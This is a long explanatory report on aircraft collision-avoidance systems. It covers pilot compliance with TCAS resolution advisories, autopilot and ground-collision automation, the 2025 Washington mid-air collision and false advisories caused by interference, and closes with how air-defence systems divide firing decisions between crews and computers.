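Without procedures, controllers do not know what to do when an RA appears on their screen. Under ICAO's rules, responsibility passes when the aircraft leaves its clearance or the pilot reports an RA, not when the screen shows one. If controllers had to stop giving instructions whenever an RA appeared, they would also stop helping crews whose RA required no change of path. But if they carried on as before, they could knowingly give an instruction that contradicted the RA.

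The information can also mislead. It shows what TCAS has instructed, which may differ from what the crew are doing. Over Überlingen, the screen would have shown a climb RA for an aircraft that was descending. The information may also be several seconds old, since ground radars typically update every four to ten seconds, and the RA may have changed in that time. TCAS II and ACAS Xa encode their messages differently, so the ground system must interpret each type correctly.

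These weaknesses matter most if controllers use the display to work out a new manoeuvre. They matter much less if the display only warns controllers to stop ordering climbs and descents, because even a late message could prevent them from repeating a contrary instruction.

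## How often pilots obey, and letting the autopilot do it

The messages that could warn controllers of an RA also let researchers check whether pilots follow it. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used these messages to study a year of radar recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours and 1,256 first RAs. The study kept the 1,176 RAs that lasted at least eight seconds, because a crew may not have time to respond to a shorter one. It also excluded "monitor vertical speed" RAs, which could not be scored because the messages omit their speed limits, leaving 1,032.

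Radar is an imperfect tool for measuring how pilots respond to RAs. It updates only every four seconds, so the exact start of an RA is uncertain, and the tracking software smooths the vertical speeds. Flight recorders would be more precise, but airlines seldom share what they learn from them.

### Two ways of scoring the same flights

The first edition of the study, in October 2020, scored pilots by a guide that EUROCONTROL had written with IATA, the airlines' trade association. This scoring, which later editions call Method A, compares the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the RA with the speed the RA requires. By this measure, crews followed 38 per cent of RAs and flew 34 per cent in the opposite direction. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) reported these figures in *What's going on up there?*, in EUROCONTROL's safety magazine, and added that crews had responded to about 40 per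 cent of "level off" RAs by increasing their vertical speed instead of reducing it.

Some experts who saw the results objected to the scoring. A pilot in level flight who responds as the designers of TCAS II assumed takes 8.1 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet a minute, just missing the eight-second mark. The problem is worse for a crew who are climbing fast when they hear "level off". If they are climbing at 2,100 feet a minute, a typical rate in these encounters, and respond as the designers assumed, they are still climbing at about 650 feet a minute after eight seconds. Method A can count that as an opposite response.

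The second edition, published in February 2021, therefore added Method B. It allows for the pilot's reaction time, the limit on acceleration and the aircraft's vertical speed when the RA began, and it tolerates an error of 300 feet a minute. A pilot who is changing vertical speed quickly enough gets credit before reaching the required rate. A response counts as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction since the RA.

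The 2022 edition gives the results of both methods. Adding up its Method B scores for all types of aircraft gives almost the same set of RAs as Method A, so the two are directly comparable:

| Response eight seconds after the RA | Method A (1,032 RAs) | Method B (1,029 RAs) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 391 (38%) | 561 (55%) |
| Right direction, too weak | 247 (24%) | 318 (31%) |
| No response | Not a separate category | 94 (9%) |
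| Opposite | 348 (34%) | 10 (1%) |
| Excessive | 46 (4%) | 46 (4%) |

Nearly all the opposite responses disappear under Method B. Of the 348 counted under Method A, 315 were to "level off" RAs, and only one of those RAs has an opposite response under Method B. The article's explanation that pilots were speeding up was therefore wrong for almost all of these responses. Michalski and Drozdowski themselves suspect that Method A overcounts opposite responses, though they want aircraft recorder data to settle the question.

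The share of RAs that crews followed depends less on the scoring method. At twelve seconds, when nearly every pilot should have reached the required speed, Method A gives 55 per cent and Method B 54 per cent, so the best estimate from these recordings is a little over half.

At twelve seconds, Method A classed 19 per cent of the remaining "level off" RAs as opposite responses. Most of these crews had probably begun to slow their climb or descent but were still moving towards the other aircraft's altitude. That matters a great deal if the other aircraft is climbing or descending, but little otherwise.

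### Which advisories crews follow

Two-thirds of the RAs were "level off" RAs, typically for aircraft quickly approaching their assigned altitude. Crews followed these about twice as often as RAs to climb or descend. The table uses Method B at eight seconds.

| Type of RA | Number | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
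| Descend | 122 | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Level off | 759 | 63% | 28% | 4% | 0% | 5% |

A "level off" RA only requires a crew to do early what they were about to do anyway. A climb or descend RA requires a bigger change, particularly from a crew in level flight. The recordings include 38 cases in which a crew in level flight received a climb or descend RA. The aircraft did not respond at all in 24 of them, and the crew followed the RA in only two. Crews who were already climbing followed a climb RA 40 per cent of the time.

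Extra time didn't help much with climb RAs. Of the 91 still in force at twelve seconds, 71 had the same score as at eight. Of the 38 crews with a weak response at twelve seconds, 33 had already been weak at eight and five had been following properly. Crews with a "level off" RA were more likely to catch up. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots put off levelling until they reach the altitude the controller assigned, and the figures are consistent with that.

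Airline crews followed 59 per cent of RAs by Method B, compared with 51 per cent for cargo crews, 41 per cent for military and other operators, and 40 per cent for business jets. The cargo and military groups are small, with 35 and 46 RAs. The groups differed most clearly in the share of RAs with no response at all, which was 6 per cent for airlines, 16 per cent for business jets and 30 per cent for the military group. It made little difference whether the aircraft was registered in a country that belonged to the European safety system.

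Version 7.1 of TCAS II depends on crews obeying a second RA when the first has stopped working. The recordings contain only 29 second RAs that strengthened or reversed the first, and crews followed nine of them by Method A's strict count. This evidence is limited, and only five of the 29 were reversals, but it matters because the first manoeuvre has already failed in these encounters.

Some crews cannot receive RAs. In two weeks of the same recordings, 0.6 per cent of airline flights spent more than five minutes above 10,000 feet in the mode that gives only traffic advisories. The researchers believe most crews had selected it by mistake. The traffic display still shows other aircraft in this mode, so a crew can easily overlook the error. On another 1.4 per cent of flights, TCAS was not working.

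### What disobedience does to the spacing

Michalski and Drozdowski also looked at how far apart the aircraft were, vertically, at the closest point of approach. They took encounters in which the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, and left out aircraft that had received more than one RA. For climb and descend RAs, the average spacing by Method B was:

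| Response | Climb RA: feet (cases) | Descend RA: feet (cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 625 (2) | 393 (5) |
| Too weak | – (0) | 336 (3) |
| No response | 297 (17) | 250 (9) |
| Opposite | 129 (1) | 69 (1) |

The averages fall in the expected order, and the closest pass was 24 feet, by a crew who had not responded to a climb RA. But the table covers only 38 cases. Choosing encounters by their final spacing also distorts the comparison, because a crew who obeyed and ended up 1,100 feet from the other aircraft would be left out. That may partly explain why 26 of the 38 cases involve no response. The study includes no estimate of how close each pair would have come without TCAS, so the averages can't measure how much spacing compliance added.

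For "level off" RAs there was no clear pattern. Crews who levelled off too weakly passed farther from the traffic, on average, than crews who followed the RA. Many of these aircraft were going to level off 1,000 feet apart anyway, in which case a late response does no visible harm. One aircraft in the study took more than 20 seconds to respond and still passed 952 feet from the other. An airline that judged compliance by outcomes would conclude that its pilots were doing fine, and the pilots might think so too.

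### What pilots report

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) approached the question through the pilots. Earlier estimates of how often crews did not follow RAs had varied widely. IATA's keyword search of incident databases gave 4 per cent worldwide and 1 per cent in Europe, while data from 2011 gave about 35 per cent in en-route airspace. In the 2011 data, crews flew the wrong vertical speed in 21 per cent of RAs, did not react in 11 per cent and flew in the opposite direction in 3 per cent. That breakdown is much closer to Method B's than to Method A's.

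An online survey drew 3,800 pilots from some 90 countries. About 36 per cent had experienced an RA in the previous five years, and 15 per cent of those who went on to the next question had not followed at least one, or had not followed it precisely. From the pilots' reported numbers, EUROCONTROL estimated that crews had not followed about 229 of at least 2,048 RAs, or 11 per cent. The survey relied on volunteers' memories of breaking a rule, and more than a quarter of the pilots who admitted to it did not say how often.

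The survey and the radar recordings disagree less than their figures of 11 and 45 per cent suggest. Of the 139 pilots who described what they had done, 46 per cent had made no manoeuvre and 6 per cent had gone the wrong way. Applied to the survey's 11 per cent, those shares come to roughly 6 per cent of all RAs, against 10 per cent in the radar data. Most of the gap is in weak responses, which make up about 4 per cent of RAs in the survey and 31 per cent on radar. Pilots probably remember deciding to ignore an RA, but they may never learn that they climbed at 900 feet a minute when they should have climbed at 1,500.

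Of the pilots who had not followed an RA, 131 gave a reason:

| Reason | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Saw the traffic, or avoided it by eye | 59 |
| RA ended before they could respond | 20 |
| Too close to the ground | 14 |
| Did not trust the RA | 6 |
| Approach to parallel or closely spaced runways | 6 |
| Contrary instruction from a controller | 5 |
| Knew that the other crew were already reacting | 4 |
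| Other reasons | 17 |

Conflict with a controller's instruction, which led to the Überlingen collision, accounts for only five of the 131 answers. Most pilots who refuse an RA now do so because they believe they can see the other aircraft. EUROCONTROL counted 38 per cent of the reasons as possibly legitimate, including distrust of the RA and approaches to parallel runways. That is generous, because ICAO's rule accepts either reason only if following the RA would endanger the aircraft. In 73 per cent of the remaining 81 answers, pilots said they could see the traffic.

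Pilots are more likely to see the traffic at low altitude. Of the RAs that pilots had not followed, 46 per cent came below 3,000 feet, compared with 13 per cent of those they had followed. But low altitude can't explain every RA that pilots didn't follow. In the radar recordings, crews above 29,000 feet followed only four of 28 climb RAs by Method A's strict standard, and at that height crews can seldom see the traffic in time.

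### When crews decide against the command

EUROCONTROL sorts failures by the step at which the crew go wrong. They may not notice the RA, misread it, decide not to follow it, or try to follow it but fly it badly. In all seven of the real incidents EUROCONTROL uses as illustrations, the crew noticed the RA, understood it and decided not to follow it.

In two of the incidents, the pilots relied on what they saw instead of following the RA. The crew of a regional jet on approach saw an ultralight aircraft ahead, and the pilot judged that it was already above him when it was 200 feet below. He descended against a climb RA until TCAS reversed it to a descent, and the aircraft passed about 130 metres apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. In the other incident, a business jet crew on approach had a small Cessna in sight and ignored a climb RA because they did not realise that the Cessna was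 also descending. The aircraft passed at the same altitude, 0.2 nautical miles apart. Following the RA would have separated them vertically by more than 250 feet.

The crew of a Boeing 777 rejected an RA that told them to descend through the altitude of a business jet climbing from below. The captain was afraid that descending would bring the aircraft closer together, so the crew levelled off instead. The aircraft passed half a mile apart, with 100 to 200 feet between them vertically. TCAS avoids crossing RAs where it can, because the pilot sees a red square below on the traffic display while hearing an instruction to descend.

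The crew of a small business jet made the same choice as the Tupolev crew. They obeyed a crossing climb RA for nine seconds, then followed a controller's order to descend while the RA was still displayed. They read back the controller's orders twice without mentioning the RA. The controller realized what was happening and told them to follow TCAS, but six seconds later the aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally.

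Only one of the seven refusals is easy to justify. A regional jet had broken off its landing and was flying at 1,800 feet when another aircraft took off beneath it. TCAS issued a descend command. The pilot could see the traffic, considered the ground the greater danger and turned away behind the other aircraft.

These incidents come from investigations, and investigators rarely hear about a crew that merely climbed too slowly. The incidents are therefore good evidence about refusals, but they don't show how common refusals are.

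### When crews try and fall short

The radar recordings are the better evidence of how pilots carry out advisories, although they don't show whether a crew refused or was slow to notice. Most non-compliance in European airspace consists of pilots responding in the right direction but too weakly. These weak responses would outnumber refusals three to one even if all 104 cases of no response or an opposite response were refusals.

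Surprise is a plausible cause. One large European short-haul airline recorded one RA for every 6,500 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years. The pilot must then usually disconnect the autopilot and, with an alarm sounding, fly by hand to a vertical speed that passengers will feel. This conflicts with the habit of handling the controls gently, which is a good one in normal flight.

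Training covers this only partly. About 90 per cent of pilots who had followed their RA had a test on RAs every year, as did 84 per cent of those who had not. But only about 30 per cent of pilots had practised crossing RAs, and none reported practising a reversal. Of the pilots who had followed their RA, 46 per cent knew beforehand that a simulator session would include one, compared with 59 per cent of those who had not. EUROCONTROL infers that unannounced practice produces better reactions. That is reasonable, though airlines that don't announce RAs in the simulator may also train their pilots better in other ways.

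A clearer rule or stricter monitoring by airlines can influence a pilot who sees the traffic and decides to carry on despite the advisory, but it does little for one who believes he has complied.

### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

Airbus has built a function that lets the autopilot fly an RA. If the autopilot is on when TCAS issues the RA, it stays on and changes the vertical speed to comply. If it is off, the pilot flies the RA by hand, following the flight director, a set of guidance bars on the main display that show how to move the nose. In 2017 EUROCONTROL reported that the function was available on all Airbus types except the A340, as a retrofit on older aircraft, and thought that other manufacturers were unlikely to offer one soon because of patents.

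The autopilot aims for the vertical speed the RA requires plus 200 feet a minute, so the crew can easily see on their instruments that it is complying. For a "level off" it aims for zero. It begins without delay, and EUROCONTROL considers this equivalent to a pilot who reacts in three to five seconds and accelerates at 0.15 to 0.25 g. When the RA ends, the autopilot guides the aircraft back to the altitude the crew had selected.

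Leaving aside the extra 200 feet a minute, the formula given earlier has an aircraft in that range moving between about 685 and 760 feet with 35 seconds to go, against 711 for the designers' assumed pilot. The autopilot therefore does about as well as the assumed pilot. It does better than the pilots in the radar recordings, of whom only about a third flew a climb or descend RA as the calculations assume.

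EUROCONTROL's experts compared possible remedies by judging how well each would work against every type of failure on their list. The autopilot function scored 49 points, compared with 12 for training and enforcing the rule, 9 for slowing the aircraft's approach to its assigned altitude and 4 for practising more complicated RAs. These scores are opinions, and the radar study can't be used to test them because it did not record which aircraft had the function. By Method B, crews of the Airbus A320 family followed 61 per cent of RAs and crews of the Boeing 737-800 and 737-900 followed 54 per cent. The researchers saw no clear difference between the two manufacturers.

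The crew can still disconnect the autopilot and fly the RA by hand, or refuse it. But refusing now takes an action, whereas in an ordinary cockpit a crew can refuse by doing nothing. That should help most with the crews in level flight who never responded, and least with a pilot who has the traffic in sight and has made up his mind. A crew who distrust a crossing RA might even disconnect halfway through, when the aircraft is close to the other's altitude, which would be worse than not having started.

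The flight director leaves more to the pilot than the autopilot does. Its guidance bars can correct a weak response if the pilot follows them. Many RAs come while a pilot is flying by hand. In the survey, the pilot was flying at least partly by hand before 30 per cent of the RAs that crews followed and 41 per cent of those they did not.

Airbus also has a function that prevents many RAs. After a traffic advisory, it reduces the aircraft's vertical speed as the aircraft nears its assigned altitude, provided the autopilot or flight director is on. An aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet a minute towards a level 1,000 feet below another then reduces its climb rate early enough to avoid a "level off" RA. Two-thirds of RAs in European airspace are of this kind, so preventing them may do more for pilots' trust in the remaining RAs than instruction would.

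### An aircraft that takes the controls

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System works even if the pilot hasn't left an autopilot on. The US Air Force began fitting it in 2014 to guard against crashes into the ground, which happen when fighter pilots black out in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up or concentrate too long on a target.

The computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g. It compares this path with a stored terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, flies this recovery and returns control to the pilot.

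The designers required the system to do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and prevent collisions, in that order of priority. It therefore acts only after an attentive pilot would have pulled up, so a pilot flying low on purpose seldom notices it. A pilot who disagrees can cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick.

In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at him over the radio to recover. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive as he was regaining consciousness. A command display would have been useless to him while he was unconscious. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving about ten pilots.

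Such a tally is easier to interpret than TCAS II's record, because an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would otherwise almost certainly crash. The system's task is also simpler in one respect, since the ground does not manoeuvre and the computer needs no assumption about whether another crew will obey.

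## How reliable the advisories are, and when they are wrong or withheld

Nobody can count the collisions TCAS II has prevented, because crews who follow an RA seldom learn what would have happened if they had ignored it. Engineers therefore simulate encounters between aircraft, running each one with and without TCAS, and compare the results.

### Simulating each encounter twice

Collisions are so rare that the simulations count near mid-air collisions instead. In these, two aircraft pass less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. The main result is the risk ratio:

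risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS ÷ probability without TCAS

A ratio of 0 would mean that TCAS prevented all of them, a ratio of 1 that it made no difference, and a ratio above 1 that it made flying more dangerous.

Kuchar and Drumm describe how Lincoln Laboratory calculates the ratio:

1. Engineers collect thousands of hours of radar recordings and pick out the close encounters.
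2. They work out how often each speed, angle and acceleration occurs in those encounters. This statistical description is the encounter model.
3. A program draws values at random from the model to create new encounters.
4. The computer flies each encounter with and without TCAS. It runs the same certified software as a real unit, adds sensor errors, and makes an assumption about how the pilots respond.
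5. The engineers combine the results with the probability of other failures, such as a transponder that stops reporting altitude.

The laboratory's computers could simulate a million encounters in about three and a half hours. The method suits air traffic because airliners fly in much the same way every day, so there are plenty of recordings to learn from. This is probably less true of hostile aircraft.

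A pilot may also see the other aircraft and avoid it. In the simulation, the chance of spotting it in each time step is β × A ÷ r², where A is the visible area of the aircraft and r is its distance. The constant β depends on the visibility, the number of pilots looking and whether an alert has prompted them to look. Halving the distance quadruples the chance, so pilots are most likely to see the other aircraft when little time is left to avoid it.

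In simulated European encounters between two aircraft with TCAS, the risk fell about fiftyfold (a risk ratio of about 0.02) if both crews responded correctly, but only about fourfold (0.23) if one crew did not respond.

Real crews fall somewhere between these cases. In the European radar recordings described earlier, crews did not respond or went the wrong way in about 10 per cent of all RAs, and in 27 per cent of climb and descend RAs. Suppose that the two crews in an encounter behave independently, that a weak response works as well as a full one, and that TCAS makes no difference if neither crew responds. With 10 per cent of crews failing to respond, the ratio is

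0.81 × 0.02 + 0.18 × 0.23 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.07

With 27 per cent it is 0.17. These rough estimates overstate the benefit of TCAS by treating weak responses as full ones, but crews may also be more likely to ignore an RA when the encounter is harmless, which would bias the estimates the other way. The FAA booklet gives a similar result from safety studies done during development, which found less than a tenth as many near mid-air collisions with TCAS as without it.

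### Collisions that TCAS causes

A low risk ratio can hide the fact that TCAS causes some near mid-air collisions. Chludzinski calls a near mid-air collision unresolved if it would have happened without TCAS and TCAS failed to prevent it. If the aircraft would have passed safely without TCAS, the near mid-air collision is induced. The risk ratio adds the two together:

risk ratio = (unresolved + induced) ÷ near mid-air collisions without TCAS

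For example, if 100 encounters would end in near mid-air collisions without TCAS, and TCAS prevents 95 of these but causes two others, seven still occur and the ratio is 0.07.

TCAS can cause a near mid-air collision because it assumes that the other aircraft will continue in a straight line. If that aircraft begins to climb or descend just after TCAS chooses an RA, the RA may take the crew towards it. A wrong altitude report from the other aircraft can have the same effect.

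The change from "adjust vertical speed" to "level off" in version 7.1 solved 60 simulated encounters but caused failures in 17 others. Thirteen of the 17 involved an aircraft without TCAS and were already marginal. They failed because a subsequent RA came one second earlier or later than before.

A slow response can also make an RA harmful. Lincoln Laboratory simulated TCAS on the Global Hawk, a large uncrewed aircraft whose pilot is on the ground and responds after a delay. The risk ratio rose sharply once the delay exceeded 10 to 15 seconds, especially at low altitude. With a long enough delay, the aircraft was at more risk with TCAS than without it, partly because the new direction could be wrong by the time the aircraft responded to a reversal.

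Sometimes it isn't clear whether TCAS induced a collision. The two aircraft over Überlingen were on a collision course at the same altitude, so the collision would count as unresolved in a simulation of their original flight paths. But the BFU concluded that the controller's late order would have separated them if TCAS had not intervened, and by that standard the collision was induced.

### Advisories that nobody needed

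A much more common fault is an RA for aircraft that would have passed safely anyway. Between June 2005 and January 2006, Lincoln Laboratory counted 1,725 RAs within 60 nautical miles of a radar near Boston. They occurred over about 200,000 flight hours, an average of nine a day or one every 116 flight hours. Kuchar and Drumm put this rate at about ten times the usual rate around European airports.

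If all these RAs had been necessary, there would have been nine dangerous encounters a day around Boston. Part of the explanation is that US controllers often let pilots keep clear of other aircraft by eye in good weather, and TCAS cannot detect when a pilot is doing this. Many of the RAs came on the approaches to two parallel runways at Boston's airport, where aircraft routinely land side by side. Others involved small private aircraft, which fly closer to other traffic in the United States than in Europe.

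Very few RAs prevent a collision. Kuchar and Drumm estimated that without TCAS there would be about one mid-air collision over Europe every three years. The later European recordings contain 1,256 first RAs in a year, which implies roughly 3,800 RAs for each collision avoided. The recordings cover only part of Europe, so the true ratio is probably higher.

The other 3,799 were not necessarily mistakes. TCAS has to issue an RA up to 35 seconds before the aircraft pass, with no information about whether one of them is about to level off, so an RA can be a reasonable precaution even if it proves unnecessary. Many of the other RAs also prevent near misses. But a pilot's own experience will almost always suggest that the RA could have been ignored.

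Unnecessary RAs may have weakened compliance around Boston. When TCAS told crews there to climb, only 13 per cent responded as quickly and strongly as the designers assumed. Another 63 per cent climbed too slowly or too late, and 24 per cent moved in the opposite direction. In the later European recordings, only 3 per cent of responses to climb RAs were in the opposite direction, though the researchers scored them differently. Kuchar and Drumm believe some of the Boston pilots had seen the other aircraft and decided the RA was unnecessary. Crews who have often been right to ignore an RA may also ignore one when they are looking at the wrong aircraft.

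Following an unnecessary RA should at least cause little disruption. The FAA's early studies found that in 90 per cent of cases an aircraft had to move less than 300 feet. In service, however, aircraft often moved much further and disrupted controllers' work, which was one reason for version 7.0.

ACAS X is meant to issue fewer RAs without reducing protection. In FAA simulation studies, ACAS Xa improved safety by 20 per cent and reduced alerts by 65 per cent, but no airliner was using the system when US investigators reviewed it in January 2026.

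### Aircraft that TCAS cannot detect

TCAS can also fail by giving no RA at all. How much it can do depends on the other aircraft's equipment:

| Other aircraft | Alerts from TCAS II |
|---|---|
| No working transponder | None |
| Transponder that does not report altitude | TA only, and none above 15,500 feet |
| Transponder that reports altitude | TA and RA |
| TCAS II set to give only TAs | TA and RA |
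| TCAS II set to give RAs | TA and coordinated RA |

The first row includes many gliders and ultralights, which may carry no electronics at all. The FAA requires altitude-reporting transponders above 10,000 feet and around large airports, so airliners are most exposed to aircraft without them at low altitude away from the busiest airports. Pilots there have to look out for such aircraft themselves.

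### The Washington collision of 29 January 2025

TCAS also withholds RAs near the ground, even when it is tracking the other aircraft correctly. On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, DC, collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the collision and reported in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) that the jet carried TCAS II, the helicopter's transponder was working, and TCAS operated as designed.

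The controller had asked the jet's crew to switch to a different runway, and they were making a low turn towards it at night. The helicopter was flying south along the river. Its instructor pilot twice told the controller that he had the jet in sight and would keep clear of it, although the NTSB found that he had not positively identified it.

About 20 seconds before the collision, when the jet was 448 feet above the ground, its crew heard "traffic, traffic". The aircraft were about a nautical mile apart and closing at roughly 200 knots. The pilots did not mention the alert to each other. They were busy with the landing and had been trained not to manoeuvre on a TA alone. They saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

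No RA followed because TCAS II does not issue RAs below 900 feet above the ground in a descent or 1,100 feet in a climb. If the jet had been 50 feet lower when TCAS detected the helicopter, the crew would not have heard the TA either, because TCAS silences the spoken TA below 400 feet in a descent.

The limits date from the system's early years, when arriving aircraft received RAs against aircraft waiting on the ground to take off. Kuchar and Drumm add that the limits help prevent RAs from conflicting with high ground. Mode S transponders now report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which would remove many false conflicts with waiting aircraft, but nobody had changed the limits.

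In the last 20 seconds, the crew therefore had an alarm and a status display, but no command. The NTSB thought the crew would probably have followed an RA, as their airline had trained them to do, and that this might have prevented the collision.

The NTSB also found that ACAS Xa, a newer system, would have given the TA eight seconds earlier, but it has the same altitude limits as TCAS II and would not have given an RA. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wagner (2026) reports that lowering the altitude limit to 300 feet in the simulation reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 90 per cent. A developmental version of ACAS X for helicopters would have reduced the risk by more than half, even with the jet's limits unchanged.

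The simulations show how much a lower limit would have helped in this encounter, but not how many unnecessary RAs it would cause on other landings. Between January 2018 and February 2025, aeroplanes and helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. With a lower limit, some of these encounters might have produced RAs for crews who were about to land. A crew that gets an RA to climb at that point usually has to abandon the landing and fly back into crowded airspace.

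The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits for ACAS X first, and to require them only if they prove safe. Its other recommendations on collision avoidance were to:

- install ACAS X on new aircraft, and on existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS;
- complete the standard for the helicopter version, and require it for helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports;
- add the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative height to the spoken TA;
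- show on traffic displays which way other aircraft are moving;
- require cockpit displays that use the positions other aircraft broadcast, with audible alerts.

A system using those broadcasts would have given the jet's crew a first spoken warning 59 seconds before the collision, with the helicopter's direction and distance. The helicopter pilots' tablets could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision, but their helmets could not receive the tablets' audio.

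The NTSB mainly blamed the FAA for putting a helicopter route so close to the runway's approach path, and treated the limits of the alerting equipment as a contributing factor. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet, over the eastern shore, would have passed only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. The NTSB also cited the controllers' reliance on pilots to keep apart by eye as a cause. An RA would have been a last defence against these failures, as it was meant to be over Überlingen.

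### False advisories from outside signals

About a month later, crews approaching the same airport received RAs, but the FAA confirmed that there was no conflicting traffic, according to AirlineGeeks' *Cruz Reveals Cause of False Traffic Alerts*. One crew at about 1,200 feet told the controller that "there was something diving straight onto us".

At a Senate hearing on 27 March, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the 1 March alerts by testing counter-drone equipment. He said the equipment used the same radio band as TCAS, despite an earlier warning from the FAA. FlightGlobal reports that the acting head of the FAA confirmed his account at the hearing. Shepardson (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts*, that the interference affected at least a dozen flights, some of which abandoned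 their landings.

FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports a Secret Service statement that the agency had tested no drone system in the Washington area on 1 March. The FAA later told congressional staff that it had traced the false alerts to Secret Service equipment at a nearby military site, according to a 14 April letter from Representatives Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The FAA had counted ten RAs and three abandoned landings in the first week of March. It said that the Secret Service had operated the equipment outside the agreed limits and without notice.

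The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since the Secret Service denied testing, and the letter asked whether the equipment had been on for a test or because of a real drone. It also said the Department of Homeland Security had begun an internal investigation.

In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a notice about weaknesses in TCAS II that could allow outside signals to interfere with it. The agency considered this unlikely outside a laboratory. The March alerts show that interference can also happen without anyone intending to deceive a crew.

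### What a crew should do with a false RA

A crew who receive a false RA should follow it, because they have no reliable way to tell that it is false. It has the same sound and the same green arc as a real one. Seeing no traffic is weak evidence that the RA is false, since pilots often fail to see real traffic, especially at night. The American exception for crews who have the other aircraft in sight doesn't apply, because there is no other aircraft.

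The priority rule and its exceptions therefore apply to a false RA as they do to a real one. Crews' reports to the controller are especially useful when an RA is false, because the controller can then tell other pilots that several crews have reported traffic that isn't there.

Following a false RA is usually much less dangerous than ignoring a real one. No other crew is manoeuvring in response, so the main danger is other aircraft nearby. TCAS II also gives no descend RA below 1,100 feet above the ground, and no "increase descent" RA below 1,450 feet. A false RA near the runway is therefore likely to lead to an abandoned landing, as happened three times in March 2025.

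This reasoning depends on false RAs being rare. If they became frequent in one area, crews would have good reason to doubt the next one, and some would ignore a real RA. The worst response would be to leave each crew to guess during an RA. The authorities should switch off the source of the interference as soon as they find it. If they can't, they could tell crews in advance to use traffic-advisory-only mode there. Those crews would lose the protection of RAs, but their TCAS units would signal to others that they would not be following one.

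## Commands to fire: how air defence divides the decision

An air-defence crew that fires on a false identification may destroy an airliner or a friendly aircraft, whereas a flight crew that follows a false RA usually has to do no more than abandon a landing or change altitude by a few hundred feet. Armed forces therefore usually divide an engagement into stages and decide beforehand who is responsible for each, rather than leaving the whole decision to a computer or a person.

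### Six stages and three modes

First the radar detects an object and the computer forms a track. The crew or the computer must then identify the object from its movements, reports by friendly units, and its replies to IFF (identification friend or foe), the coded exchange between military interrogators and transponders. The decision to engage and the launch follow. The last stage is stopping, which can mean cancelling an order before launch, ceasing fire or, with some missiles, destroying the weapon in flight.

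Names for the modes vary from one weapon to another, but the usual division is this:

| Stage | Manual | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Computer, with operators correcting it | Computer | Computer |
| Identify | Person, from the displayed evidence | Computer proposes a label, and a person can change it | Computer, using criteria that people set beforehand |
| Decide | Person | Person, often with an engagement recommendation | Computer, using criteria that people set beforehand |
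| Fire | Person | Person | Computer |
| Stop | Person | Person | Person, if there is time |

Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system, has the last two modes. In semi-automatic mode, its computer ranks threats and recommends an engagement. Crews have used automatic mode mainly against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for much discussion.

Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, links a radar to computers, displays and several kinds of missile. Its crew can store rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, that pair a description of a track with an action. A rule might cover any track that is low, fast, heading for the ship and not answering identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. Depending on how the crew write the rule, a matching track can trigger an alert, a recommendation or an engagement. The captain can also block all launches with a physical key.

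Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that ships carry as a last defence against missiles. In its automatic anti-air mode it searches, tracks, chooses a target and fires with no further order. The crew can combine this mode with a "hold fire" setting, which blocks only the firing. When the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, one of its two Phalanx guns was not working and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" set.

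### What happens if nobody acts

The modes differ most in what happens if the person does nothing, which is likely when people are tired, busy or unsure.

| Output of the machine | If the crew do nothing | If the machine is wrong, the crew must |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation to fire | No shot | Refuse |
| Recommendation to hold | No shot | Fire against the advice |
| Firing unless stopped | Shot | Notice the mistake and intervene in time |

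An engagement recommendation is a command display in the sense used earlier, and a crew can defeat it by hesitating, just as pilots in level flight often defeat a climb RA. In an automatic mode, hesitating does not stop the weapon, so the supervisor has to find a reason for doubt before it fires. A missile flying at 600 knots covers two nautical miles in 12 seconds, so a person watching a gun that opens fire at about that distance has very little chance to think through an objection.

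Instead of only recommending a hold, engineers can build one into the weapon so that the crew cannot fire. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired officer who commanded three Aegis cruisers, says the ship's system automatically challenges a target before any missile launch and will not fire if the target returns a valid reply in Mode 5, the encrypted form of IFF. Silence does not block the shot, though an aircraft may be silent because it is hostile, because its transponder has failed or because the ship's own equipment has lost the reply.

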